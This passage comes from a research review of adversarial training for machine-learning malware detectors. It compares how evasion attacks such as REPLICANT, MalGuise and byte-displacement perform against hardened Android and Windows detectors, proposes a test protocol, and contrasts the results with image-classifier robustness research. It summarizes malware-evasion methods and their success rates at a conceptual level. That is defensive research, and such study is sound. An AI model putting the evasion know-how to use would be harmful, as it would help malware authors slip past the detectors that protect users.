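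The time attacks take also limits the number of test files. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* that evaluating robustness takes a lot of computation because it requires so many adversarial examples. At AIMED's speed of 45.3 seconds per example, attacking 1,000 files would take more than 12 hours on one machine, and the tester would have to repeat this for every detector.

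### Making the attacks comparable and strong

McFadden and colleagues give competing attacks the same capability set and the same access to the detector, to separate the effect of an attack's search from that of its modifications. They call this condition attacker parity and show why it matters with AdvDroidZero, an older search designed for 662 modifications. The table lists the average success of both attacks against unhardened Android detectors.

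| Search | With 662 modifications | With the full capability set |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| REPLICANT | 76.6% | 95.5% |

If each attack had used the set of modifications that suited it best, REPLICANT would have led by almost 44 points. With the same 662 modifications, it led by about 25, so the larger set accounts for the other 19. AdvDroidZero did worse with more modifications, so giving attacks the same set can also put one at a disadvantage. McFadden and colleagues therefore let AdvDroidZero keep the smaller set in their main comparison. A defender who wants to know the worst case should test each attack under its best conditions as well as under equal ones.

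Bostani and colleagues dispute the common assumption among testers that the strongest malware attacker is one with full knowledge of the detector. Knowledge helps an attacker choose among the available modifications, but it doesn't provide new ones. With the Drebin features, their neural networks trained on PGD usually had lower relative robustness against EvadeDroid, which assumes no knowledge of the detector's internals, than against PK-Greedy, which assumes full knowledge. This evidence is indirect because relative robustness measures improvement rather than the attack's final success.

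A weak search can also make poor use of information about the target detector. In one of McFadden and colleagues' experiments, the greedy search, guided by the scores of a stand-in detector of the same type as the target, evaded the unhardened RAMDA detector 64.5% of the time, while choosing modifications at random succeeded 82.6% of the time. Random search is therefore a useful minimum standard, and withstanding an attack that can't beat it is little evidence that a detector is robust.

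Testing a hardened detector against several attacks is better than testing it against one. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested each of their hardened models against every attack they had used for training. Each model resisted the attack it was trained on, but all except one did poorly against at least one other. Testing each model only against its own training attack would have missed these weaknesses.

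### The limits of stored adversarial samples

Running attacks is slow, so a ready-made collection of modified malware is an attractive substitute. Košťál and Jureček provide one with 77,943 Windows files. They ran five programs that modify malware automatically and kept at most one version of each original, usually the one with the lowest score from EMBER, a detector trained on data from 2018. In the part of the collection sorted by malware family, 98.4% of the files that EMBER originally caught now evade it.

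EMBER was a weak detector, however. It missed 57.9% of the unmodified files in that part, while the newer EMBER2024 model caught 97.6%. Košťál and Jureček say that many of their samples evade only less robust detectors, and that the tools had limited success against more advanced ones.

A detector can do well on some modified malware without any hardening. EMBER missed 92.5% of the modified files in the family-sorted part of the collection. Košťál and Jureček trained a new detector on the unmodified collection, without adversarial examples, and it missed only 26.1% of the modified files in its test set. On the other, more varied part of the collection, a detector trained the same way missed 72.9%. Someone who tested only a hardened detector on the family-sorted part might credit adversarial training with protection that ordinary training already provides.

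Testers should also inspect the files an attack produces. One tool used to build the collection returned the same file for several different inputs in 2,475 cases and returned the input unchanged in 502. Košťál and Jureček removed these files but did not check whether the remaining programs still work. They also took EMBER's threshold from results for an earlier version of the model, so its false-positive rate may not be the intended 0.1%. Stored samples are still useful as a quick first test. If working samples evade a hardened detector, the detector has a real weakness, but catching them all doesn't show that it would catch samples from a new attack.

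### A test protocol

The following protocol would separate the main reasons why a detector might fail.

1. Hold out whole families of modifications. Train on the others, test on the missing family and repeat until each family has been the missing one. Include a detector without adversarial training and one trained on the missing family, to show the starting point and what training could have achieved.
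2. Use test malware from a later period than the training data and from many malware families. Set every threshold to the same false-positive rate on the same benign files, then measure false alarms on other benign files.
3. Check that each attack works before relying on it. Li and colleagues did this by running MalGuise against MalConv, where it reproduced the high success rate that its developers had reported.
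4. Rerun every attack against the finished detector, including at least one search that the defender did not use in training. Change the budget, the capability set and the search one at a time, so that a failure has an identifiable cause.
5. Combine families in the same file, and let the attacker try several attacks on each file. Count the file as an evasion if any attack succeeds.
6. Check that the modified programs still work. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran AIMED's output in an isolated environment, while *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) describes testing the modifications on benign programs. The second method is safer, but a change that leaves a benign program intact could still break a malicious one. Bostani and colleagues add that the changes must also survive the detector's normal preprocessing.
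7. Report detection on all unmodified test malware, along with the number of files attacked and a confidence interval that treats each file, not each run, as one observation.

A defender with little computing time can start with stored samples and short attacks and run the full protocol only on detectors that pass, because a clear failure makes the longer tests unnecessary.

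## Why does the robustness stay narrow?

A test can show where a hardened detector's protection ends without showing why. There are at least six plausible explanations, and several may be true at once. They call for different remedies, such as a more varied attack for training, a different set of features, or modified benign programs in the training data.

### Coverage: training visits too few paths

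An attack changes a program step by step until the detector's score is low enough. Adversarial training corrects the detector only for the evasive programs that the attack finds during training. If the attack keeps trying similar sequences of changes, the detector remains vulnerable to other sequences.

McFadden and colleagues use this to explain why Android detectors hardened against the greedy search, APG, remained vulnerable to the learned search, REPLICANT. REPLICANT tries more varied combinations. It also adds every evasive app it finds while its policy is still learning to the training data, which therefore includes many variants of the same malware. Rullo likewise argues that greedily selecting effective changes makes an attack's sequences less varied.

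Bostani and colleagues offer a similar explanation for one of their results. When a neural network used the small RAMDA feature set, training it on EvadeDroid also protected it well against PK-Greedy. EvadeDroid doesn't follow the detector's gradients, and they suggest that its blind exploration can reach more of a small feature space than a gradient-guided search that keeps returning to the same weak spots.

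However, coverage can't explain why training on REPLICANT left the HCC detector more vulnerable to APG than to REPLICANT itself. Bostani and colleagues also widened the search in PGD training by raising the limit on feature changes from 100 to as many as 800, while keeping attacks at 100 or fewer. The detectors gained little or nothing, and the linear classifier sometimes got worse. But a larger limit doesn't guarantee more varied examples, so this result is evidence against only the simplest version of the coverage explanation.

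In the experiment with withheld fragments, training on varied combinations of half the fragments gave almost no protection once the attacker had the other half. Explaining this by saying that training didn't cover the new fragments only restates that detectors fail on what they haven't seen. A useful explanation has to predict which unseen modifications a detector will resist.

### Feature overlap: both attacks change the same features

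A detector receives only a program's features, with no record of the tool that modified it. If the adversarial malware examples used in training often change a particular feature, the detector can learn to rely on that feature less. Other attacks that change the same feature then become less effective, even if they modify the program in a different way.

Bostani and colleagues examine this with joint feature-importance plots. A feature's horizontal position shows the number of malicious apps in which the training attack changed it, and its vertical position shows the same count for the test attack. Contours mark where features cluster, and a cluster at the top right means that both attacks often change many of the same features.

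Four such plots cover neural networks with RAMDA features, pairing training on EvadeDroid or JSMA with tests on PK-Greedy or EvadeDroid. All four show some features that matter to both the training and the test attack. Protection carried over in these cases, as the overlap explanation predicts.

But the plots include no cases where robustness failed to transfer. An obvious case to add is the network with Drebin features that gained 63.6 points against PK-Greedy, its training attack, but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid. If its plot showed just as much overlap, that would cast doubt on the explanation. Attacks also overlap more by chance when the feature set is small. Two attacks that each chose 50 features at random would share 6.6 on average if they chose from RAMDA's 379 features, but only 0.25 if they chose from the 10,000 Drebin features.

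The smoothness of the decision boundary might predict robustness better than overlap does. The boundary separates the inputs a detector flags from those it passes, and a rough one could leave evasive inputs close to almost any malicious app. To measure roughness, Bostani and colleagues generated random variants of training samples within the permitted number of changes and compared the detector's predictions for the variants with those for the originals. Higher values mean a rougher boundary. The table covers detectors trained on PGD with RAMDA features and limits of 50, 55 and 60 changes.

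| Classifier | Roughness at 50, 55 and 60 changes | Robust accuracy against PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.82, 0.82, 0.84 | 55.7%, 58.6%, 57.8% |
| Linear classifier | 0.26, 0.31, 0.26 | 74.6%, 76.0%, 77.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.16, 0.13, 0.17 | 58.1%, 18.8%, 49.2% |

The smoothest of the nine detectors was the least robust. When the attacker's limit rose from 50 to 55 changes, the decision tree lost 39 points of robust accuracy, while its roughness barely changed. Bostani and colleagues conclude that smoothness is not enough and that robustness in such feature spaces depends on whether training and attack target the same features.

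The table supports the claim about smoothness better than the claim about overlap, which it doesn't measure. A simple possible explanation for the results is that random variants test the detector in typical directions, whereas an attacker searches for the few directions in which it fails. A boundary that is smooth almost everywhere can still have a gap that such a search will find.

### Shared technique: both attacks insert optimized bytes

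For detectors that read raw bytes, Lucas and colleagues propose that protection carries over between attacks that use similar techniques. A displacement attack leaves gaps that many different instructions can fill, so the attacker can pick those that make the file look most benign. An appending attack chooses its added bytes for the same purpose. Both attacks leave a continuous block of bytes optimized to mislead the detector, so a detector that learns to give such blocks less weight should resist both.

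Comparisons of guided and random modifications provide the strongest evidence that optimization matters. In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, displacement attacks succeeded 13% of the time after training on guided displacement and 78% after training on random displacement. For appending, the rates were 30% and 79%. Training on random replacement brought no improvement, although that training run was shorter.

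Random changes are varied, so this is also evidence that variety alone does not protect a detector. Besides performing poorly, random training saved little computation, because guidance added at most 20% to the time needed to make a displacement or appending example.

Training with a single iteration of displacement per example already helped against replacement but barely against appending, where most of the benefit came from longer searches. Lucas and colleagues suggest that this is because displacement starts by moving code, which resembles replacement, while protection against appending develops only once the attack has optimized the filler bytes.

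Their training on optimized byte changes that break the program was a more direct test of the idea. If the optimized bytes are what matter, the training examples don't have to be working programs. The training helped most against the two attacks that insert optimized blocks. However, the changed bytes could be anywhere in the file, so the experiment can't show whether arranging them in blocks matters.

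The explanation fits the real attacks less well. Displacement training cut the success rate of replacement attacks, which insert no blocks, by a larger proportion than that of appending attacks, which insert them. This may be because replacement was already weak, so even a small improvement in the detector could stop many of its attempts. A shared technique may explain why some protection carries over, but it doesn't explain why most appending attacks still succeeded after displacement training.

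### Shape of the change: many small changes or a few large ones

Attacks also differ in how much of the detector's input they change. PGD shifts every pixel of an image slightly, while MalGuise reroutes function calls, which affects only parts of the image made from the file. Li and colleagues argue that robustness to dense changes doesn't provide robustness to sparse ones, or vice versa.

A linear detector shows how this can happen. Suppose that its score is the sum of the inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$. If an attacker can shift every input by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can fall by at most

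$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If the attacker can instead change only $k$ inputs, each by up to 1, the score can fall by at most the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights. Resisting this sparse attack therefore requires that sum to be small, whereas resisting the dense attack requires the sum of all the absolute weights to be small.

Suppose two detectors score a 10,000-pixel image, which a dense attack can alter by shifting every pixel by up to 2/255 and a sparse attack by changing 20 pixels. The first detector gives every pixel a weight of 0.01, so the dense attack can lower its score by 0.78 and the sparse attack by 0.2. The second gives 20 pixels a weight of 0.5 and ignores the rest, so the dense attack can lower its score by only 0.08, but the sparse attack can lower it by 10. If a malicious file scores 0.5 above the threshold, the dense attack could defeat only the first detector and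 the sparse attack only the second.

The image-based detector that Li and colleagues studied behaved like the one with evenly spread weights. Even before hardening, it stopped most MalGuise attacks but none of the PGD attacks. They attribute this to the network's earlier training on photographs, which taught it to respond to broad patterns, and to a component that keeps only the features shared by older and recent malware. Small local changes then hardly affect the score, so the MalGuise search gets little feedback on which changes to make.

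They also use the nature of the changes to explain why modifying older files in training helped against PGD but added little against MalGuise. In their view, PGD makes much the same changes to every file, so what a detector learns from old malware applies to new malware, while MalGuise's changes depend on the structure of each program.

These explanations remain untested. Li and colleagues didn't test whether MalGuise became more effective without the earlier training on photographs. PGD and MalGuise also differ in ways other than shape, such as how much access the attacker has to the detector.

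Differences in the shape of the changes can't explain the failures on Android either. In comparisons by Bostani and colleagues, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid both made sparse changes, altering at most 50 to 100 of the 10,000 Drebin features. Yet training the neural network on one attack gave it practically no protection against the other.

### Traces: the detector recognizes the tool

A modification tool leaves marks in the files it changes, such as an extra section, instructions that do nothing, or fragments from the same few benign apps. If only malware carries these marks in the training data, a detector can reduce its training error by treating them as signs of malice. It would then catch that tool's output, miss malware modified by other tools, and flag harmless programs with the same marks.

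Many training setups allow this shortcut. Bostani and colleagues modify only malware during training, as do Li and colleagues when they train on MalGuise. In their transplantation experiments, McFadden and colleagues add fragments from benign apps, but the adversarial examples containing these fragments are always labeled "malicious".

Lucas and colleagues are an exception because they also used benign programs. Their training data contained 69,743 malicious and 31,421 benign files suitable for modification, so a sign of displacement did not by itself mean that a file was malicious. Protection was still narrow, which suggests that recognizing the tool does not fully explain the narrowness. But the attack pushes malware towards a benign verdict and benign files towards a malicious one, so the kind of bytes it inserts could still reveal the correct label.

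A detector trained on many versions of a few programs could also learn a related shortcut, memorizing the parts that the attack never changes and recognizing every version by them. Lucas and colleagues give this as one reason for modifying many more programs than the 200 used in earlier work.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a hardened detector has learned the marks an attack tool leaves. The closest evidence comes from the rules that Ling and colleagues wrote to spot MalGuise. One rule caught almost all the modified malware but also flagged more than half of benign programs. Another looked for an additional section containing executable code, but it missed much of the modified malware because the attack could use spare room in the existing code section. Neither mark would be enough for a detector to rely on alone, though a trained model could combine several weak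 marks.

The ordinary performance of the hardened Android detectors gives mixed hints about whether they learned to treat fragments of benign apps as malicious, which should make them wrongly flag more benign apps. After training on REPLICANT, the F1 score in the first month of testing fell from 78.7% to 60.8% for SecSVM, a linear detector with limited weights, but only from 83.3% to 81.8% for the random forest. REPLICANT then succeeded against the random forest just 1.9% of the time, so at least one detector became very robust to this attack without a large loss in F1. However, F1 combines false alarms with missed malware, so it can't show which kind of error increased.

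Over three years of newer apps, the average F1 score of the seven detectors rose from 26.7% without hardening to 29.5% after training on REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues see this as a mild improvement in generalization. Recognizing a tool's traces wouldn't help detect new malware that the tool never modified, so the hardened detectors may have learned something broader. Or they may simply flag more apps, which would also catch more of the new malware.

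### Model and features: what the detector is able to learn

A classifier's type and input features may also limit what training can achieve. The next table shows the gains in robust accuracy after Bostani and colleagues trained three classifiers on PK-Greedy.

| Classifier | Features | Gain against PK-Greedy (points) | Gain against EvadeDroid (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Drebin (10,000) | 63.6 | 0.3 |
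| Neural network | RAMDA (379) | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| Linear classifier | Drebin (10,000) | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| Linear classifier | RAMDA (379) | 35.1 | 19.6 |
| Decision tree | Drebin (10,000) | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Decision tree | RAMDA (379) | 60.1 | 21.3 |

The neural network learned to resist PK-Greedy equally well with either feature set, but its protection carried over only with the smaller one. The other two classifiers learned little from the same attack with the Drebin features, so they had hardly any protection to carry over. The size of the feature set may affect both how much resistance a detector learns and how widely that resistance carries over.

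Bostani and colleagues suggest that linear classifiers struggle because training on new examples may undo what they learned from earlier ones. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, so changing a weight to catch one modified app alters the score of every other app with that feature. A neural network can weigh the same feature differently depending on the app's other features.

Yet a linear classifier can become robust to both of the attacks that McFadden and colleagues used. Their linear SVM, also with 10,000 Drebin features, failed completely after training on APG but stopped about 90% of both attacks after training on REPLICANT, which lowered its F1 score from 81.7% to 73.7%. The SVM therefore failed after APG training because it lacked suitable training examples.

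Small feature sets don't protect unhardened detectors either. When McFadden and colleagues attacked unhardened detectors using a stand-in of the same type, REPLICANT succeeded 92.5% of the time with RAMDA features and 98.8% with Drebin features. The difference may partly be because some modifications don't change any feature in the smaller RAMDA set. Of the available fragments, 1,739 change a RAMDA feature, while 3,143 change a Drebin feature.

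The training data matters too. Bostani and colleagues often found higher robustness with the same classifiers and feature sets in a second collection, which had about 323,000 apps. Malware and benign apps were more clearly separated there, perhaps partly because an app counted as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, compared with four in the first collection.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

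The explanations are hard to tell apart because most comparisons change several things at once. But each implies a different way to broaden the robustness, and an experiment could try those changes one at a time.

| If this is the cause | This change should widen protection | This result would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More varied paths, with the same number of examples | Equally narrow protection after varied training |
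| Feature overlap | Training on the features that the new attack uses | High overlap but no protection |
| Shared technique | Training on optimized blocks of bytes | Equal benefit from optimized bytes scattered through the file |
| Shape of the change | Training on both dense and sparse changes | Failure between attacks with changes of the same shape |
| Traces of the tool | Adding the same marks to benign training files | No extra false alarms on benign files with the marks |
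| Model and features | A more flexible model or a smaller feature set | The same narrow protection after either change |

To compare coverage with feature overlap, researchers could repeat the withheld-fragment experiment of McFadden and colleagues and sort the withheld fragments by how many of their features already appear in the training fragments. If $F_{\text{train}}$ is the set of features that the training fragments add and $F_{\text{new}}$ the set that a new fragment adds, the overlap is

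$$O=\frac{|F_{\text{train}}\cap F_{\text{new}}|}{|F_{\text{new}}|}$$

Researchers could test whether overlap or coverage matters more by adversarially training two copies of a detector on equal numbers of examples, one with a few repeated combinations of the training fragments and the other with many different combinations. If overlap matters more, both copies should resist new fragments with high overlap and fail on those with low overlap. If coverage matters more, the copy trained on many combinations should do better at the same level of overlap.

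A test for traces needs benign programs with the same changes that the tool made to malware, so that they carry the same traces. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) shows that researchers can adapt malware-modifying tools to make detectors flag benign Windows programs, but the tool should not aim for a malicious verdict in this test.

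Let $q_0(B)$ and $q_1(B)$ be the shares of a set of benign programs $B$ that the detector flags before and after hardening, and let $t(B)$ be the same programs after modification. The extra suspicion that hardening attached to the marks is

$$\big[q_1(t(B))-q_1(B)\big]-\big[q_0(t(B))-q_0(B)\big]$$

Suppose both detectors flag 1% of the unmodified programs. If the original flags 2% of the modified ones and the hardened detector flags 30%, the 28-point difference would show that the hardened detector has learned to treat the tool's marks as signs of malware. A difference near zero would make that explanation unlikely. The test requires no new training, so anyone with a hardened detector, its original version and the attack tool could run it.

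## Is the overfitting different from what image classifiers show?

Most research on adversarial training concerns image classifiers, which also tend to resist the attack they were trained on and fail against others. But "overfitting" can mean at least three things there, and only one of them clearly occurs in malware detectors.

### Three gaps between training and attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, provide a formula that helps to separate them. Let $S$ be the set of changes that the defender trains against and $T$ the set available to the attacker. $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the classifier's average worst-case losses on new inputs under each set, and $\hat L_S$ is its average worst-case loss on the training data under $S$. Then

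$$L_T-\hat L_S=(L_T-L_S)+(L_S-\hat L_S)$$

The first gap on the right comes from changes outside $S$, and the second from inputs outside the training data. Both are defined using the true worst case, but a real search may find only a smaller loss, $\tilde L_S$, which leaves a third gap, $\hat L_S-\tilde L_S$.

| Problem | Gap that grows | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure against other kinds or sizes of change | $L_T-L_S$ | An attack with changes outside $S$ |
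| Robust overfitting | $L_S-\hat L_S$ | The training attack on new inputs, repeated as training continues |
| Catastrophic overfitting | $\hat L_S-\tilde L_S$ | A stronger search on the training data |

Robustness overfitting, the term used so far for malware, covers the first and last rows.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, for 200 passes through the data, using PGD attacks that shifted pixels by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the 100th pass and then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Accuracy on unmodified test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so testing only on unmodified images would have missed the decline. On ImageNet, a much larger set, robust accuracy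 fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%. Stopping training near the peak worked as well as almost every other remedy they tried.

A close fit to the training data does not always cause such a decline. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified version of the vision transformer, a common type of image model. In their artificial data, one part of each input carries a signal and the rest is noise. If the signal is strong enough and the attack moderate, the model can fit the training data almost perfectly and still have a robust error on new data of at most

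$$\exp\!\big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(1-\tau/\lVert\mu\rVert)^2\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, SNR the signal-to-noise ratio, $\tau$ the size of the attack, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ the strength of the signal and $C$ a constant. The bound gets weaker as $\tau$ approaches $\lVert\mu\rVert$.

Catastrophic overfitting occurs in training with FGSM, a fast attack that takes a single gradient step. Rice and colleagues, citing another 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter, explain that the classifier overfits to this weak attack and that a stronger one can reveal the failure even on the training images. In their own experiments, it eventually happened with steps of 10/255. Steps of 7/255 avoided it but did not prevent robust accuracy from falling from 46.3% to 40.2% late in training.

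### Which of these occur in malware detectors?

Malware detectors clearly show the first problem for new families, new code fragments and, in some cases, larger budgets. Whether they also show robust overfitting is unknown. Lucas and colleagues checked their detectors after 10,000, 25,000 and 55,000 batches and saw no late decline, but 55,000 batches were only one pass through the data. They stopped there because training was slow and the gains were shrinking. Each batch contained four modified programs, so training used 220,000 in total, made from about 101,000 suitable files. It therefore used each file about twice on average, possibly modified differently each time.

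That run is far too short to rule out robust overfitting. The CIFAR-10 classifier began to decline only after 100 passes, and the earliest decline that Rice and colleagues describe, on photographs of house numbers, began after the ninth pass.

The malware result closest to catastrophic overfitting comes from McFadden and colleagues, whose random forest remained vulnerable to a learned search after training on a greedy one. The match is loose because the greedy search takes many steps and the test used newer malware rather than the training data. Training MalConv on displacement with a single iteration caused no such collapse in robustness, but that iteration passes through the whole program and so searches more thoroughly than one gradient step.

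### How image classifiers respond to unfamiliar attacks

The image evidence for the first problem goes back to at least 2019, when Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against two kinds of noise. Dense noise could change every pixel by up to 4/255. Concentrated noise had a limit only on the total change, so an attacker could put it on a few pixels. The classifier trained on dense noise had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against dense noise, but only 16.4% when the attacker could pick either kind for each image. The classifier trained on concentrated noise scored 53.1% in the same test, so its protection carried over to the other kind of noise much better. When the attacker could choose between adding dense noise and rotating and shifting the image, the classifier trained on dense noise scored only 8.7%.

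Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a broader benchmark, ImageNet-UA. It tests classifiers on six attacks that defenders should not use in training, among them simulated fog, simulated snow and an attack that warps the image. To make attacks of different strengths comparable, the benchmark divides a classifier's accuracy by what direct training could achieve. If $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training on $A$ itself achieves at that size, the score is

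$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The table shows the scores of classifiers trained on dense noise of increasing size.

| Largest pixel shift in training (out of 255) | Score against dense noise | Mean score against the six unseen attacks | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
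| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Up to a shift of 4, training on larger noise helped against every group of attacks. Between 4 and 16, robustness to dense noise kept rising while robustness to the unseen attacks fell. A defender who tested only on dense noise would have chosen 16, which gave less general protection and lower ordinary accuracy than 4.

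An earlier paper by the same team, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), found that training on image warping could even reduce robustness to other changes. It also recommended testing a wide range of attack sizes. Kang and colleagues show why with a classifier trained on another type of noise, which seemed to resist slight, unseen warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

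Dai and colleagues' results show that the drop can be steep and that its size depends heavily on the new attack. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on pixel shifts of up to 8/255, had a robust accuracy of 47.5% under that attack. This fell to 28.1% when the limit rose to 12/255, and to 4.4% when the attacker could choose between the original pixel shifts and warping. Offering colour changes instead of warping made no difference. When the attacker could choose among all the attacks, robust accuracy was 2.5%.

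### When training on one attack harms another

Robustness to one kind of change can conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for artificial data with one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average is a small distance $\eta$ from zero, on the side that matches the label.

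An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can move the averages of all the weak features to the wrong side, so the classifier has to rely on the strong one. But an attacker who can make a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature, so the classifier has to rely on the weak ones. If $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are a classifier's error rates under the first and second attack, then every classifier satisfies

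$$\tfrac12\,(R_\infty+R_1)\ge\tfrac12$$

A detector that always gives the same answer does equally well. The earlier example of dense and sparse attacks on a linear detector shows a similar tension, but a better detector might resist both of those attacks, while no detector can resist both here. The proof lets the attacker modify both classes, so it doesn't show that the conflict must arise in malware detection, where only malware authors try to evade the detector.

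On real images, the conflict was milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on whichever of the two kinds of noise was worse for each image. It reached a robust accuracy of 61.1% against an attacker who could also choose the worse kind for each image. Without any conflict, the best possible result would have been 66.2%, the accuracy of the classifier trained and tested on concentrated noise alone.

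Recent work finds larger conflicts between robustness to noise and robustness to more structured changes in an image's appearance. In *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026), classifiers trained only on pixel noise reached 25.5% robust accuracy against noise on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the collection. RAMP, a joint training method, matched this figure but reached only 2.9% against a colour attack. Another method, MNG, reached 30.3% against the colour attack but only 4.7% against noise.

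Xie and colleagues trace the conflict to the classifier's gradient, which measures how strongly its loss responds to small changes in the input. They assume that telling the classes apart requires a response of at least $C$ along some useful direction $u$. The smallest gradient that achieves this has size $C/\lVert u\rVert$. If the classifier must also ignore a set of colour changes $V$, it can use only the part of $u$ that lies outside $V$, and the smallest possible gradient grows to

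$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u,V)}$$

For example, if $u$ has length 1 and lies at a distance of 0.8 from $V$, the gradient must be at least 25% larger than before, so small pixel shifts have more effect. The argument holds only for small changes, and only if the useful direction overlaps with the colour changes.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, looked for conflicts across a much wider range of attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained on dense noise and trained it further on one attack at a time, for three passes each. Training on noise improved robustness to most structured changes, such as blur and fog, but training on most structured changes reduced robustness to noise. The changes in robust accuracy added up to a net loss. Some of that loss may be forgetting rather than a true conflict, because each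 stage used only one attack and could undo earlier learning.

The few malware results show less conflict. When Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on three attacks together, it resisted each attack about as well as a detector trained on that attack alone, or only somewhat worse, but ordinary detection got worse. All three attacks edit a program's bytes, though, so they may have more in common than pixel noise and colour changes do.

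### Leaving one attack out

Deepfake detection falls between image classification and malware detection, because the inputs are images but the classifier has to pick out one harmful class. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) trains five detectors on two of three attacks and tests them on the third. The attacks are FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequency patterns. The table gives the average share of attacked images that the five detectors misclassified when the attacker used a model of the same type as the detector.

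| Attack left out | Familiar faces, no adversarial training | Familiar faces, trained on the other two | New collection, no adversarial training | New collection, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 64.1% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | 48.4% | 55.5% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

"Familiar faces" are test images from the same collection as the training data. On these images, training on two attacks removed between 58% and 70% of the third attack's success, which is more than most of the transfer between malware families in Lucas and colleagues' experiments. Training on all three attacks reduced their average success rate to 1.1%. But on the new collection, adversarial training made the detectors worse in all three cases. Some of the errors there were not caused by the attacks, because the measure also counts images that a detector would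 have misclassified without an attack.

All the attacks can change each pixel by at most 9/255, so leaving one out mostly affects how the attacker searches and has much less effect on which changes the attacker can make. This is an easier test than leaving out a family of malware modifications. Serrano and colleagues also created the test images by attacking detectors that had not been adversarially trained, then replayed them against the new detectors. An attacker who adapted to the new detectors would probably succeed more often.

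Even so, training on a single attack often gave narrow protection. After training on FGSM, all five detectors misclassified less than 2% of FGSM images, but they misclassified about 51% of PGD images on average. Serrano and colleagues report no catastrophic overfitting, but they judge this by performance on unmodified images, which would not reveal it. The gap between FGSM and PGD looks much like the failure of a classifier that has adapted to a weak attack.

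Against detectors trained on PGD, FGSM had an average success rate of about 31%, compared with less than 1% for PGD itself. Because PGD is usually the stronger attack, a weak search during training cannot explain this failure. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors learn the artifacts of a particular attack, much as a malware detector might learn the traces of a modification tool.

### Adaptive tests of image defences

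Image researchers have had longer to learn that weak tests can mislead. Rice and colleagues recall that stronger attacks eventually defeated early defences such as methods for detecting adversarial images. Many other defences that relied on obscuring the gradients attackers follow also failed.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits on three kinds of noise, and it appeared to resist all three. It had learned to block dense noise by ignoring pixel values below a threshold. The gradient is zero below that threshold, so an attack that follows gradients can't find the large changes to a few pixels that would fool the classifier. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

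The malware defence PAD-SMA is a similar case. It withstood attacks until one searched its binary features more effectively. For both defences, the set of permitted changes stayed the same, and the earlier tests had failed to find attacks that worked.

Current image tests still leave room for error. Many use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run at a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. If $d_a(x)$ is the smallest change that attack $a$ finds for image $x$, a group of attacks $\mathcal A$ gives

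$$d^*(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal A} d_a(x)$$

The share of images with $d^*(x)>\varepsilon$ is then the robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, and plotting it for every $\varepsilon$ gives a full curve. For one common type of noise, the selected groups of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, using 4,000 queries per image compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. For the same noise type, changing the budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking, so a result at one budget can be misleading even when the attack is strong.

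### Where malware differs from images

The curve that Scionis and colleagues plot requires a common measure of how much an attack changes its input. Pixel noise has such a measure, but malware attacks don't. Some limit file growth, some limit the number of changed features, and some have no limit. Image attacks such as warping and fog also lack a common measure, so Kang and colleagues compare each result with that of a model trained directly on the same attack. Malware researchers could do the same, but they would have to train a separate detector on every attack.

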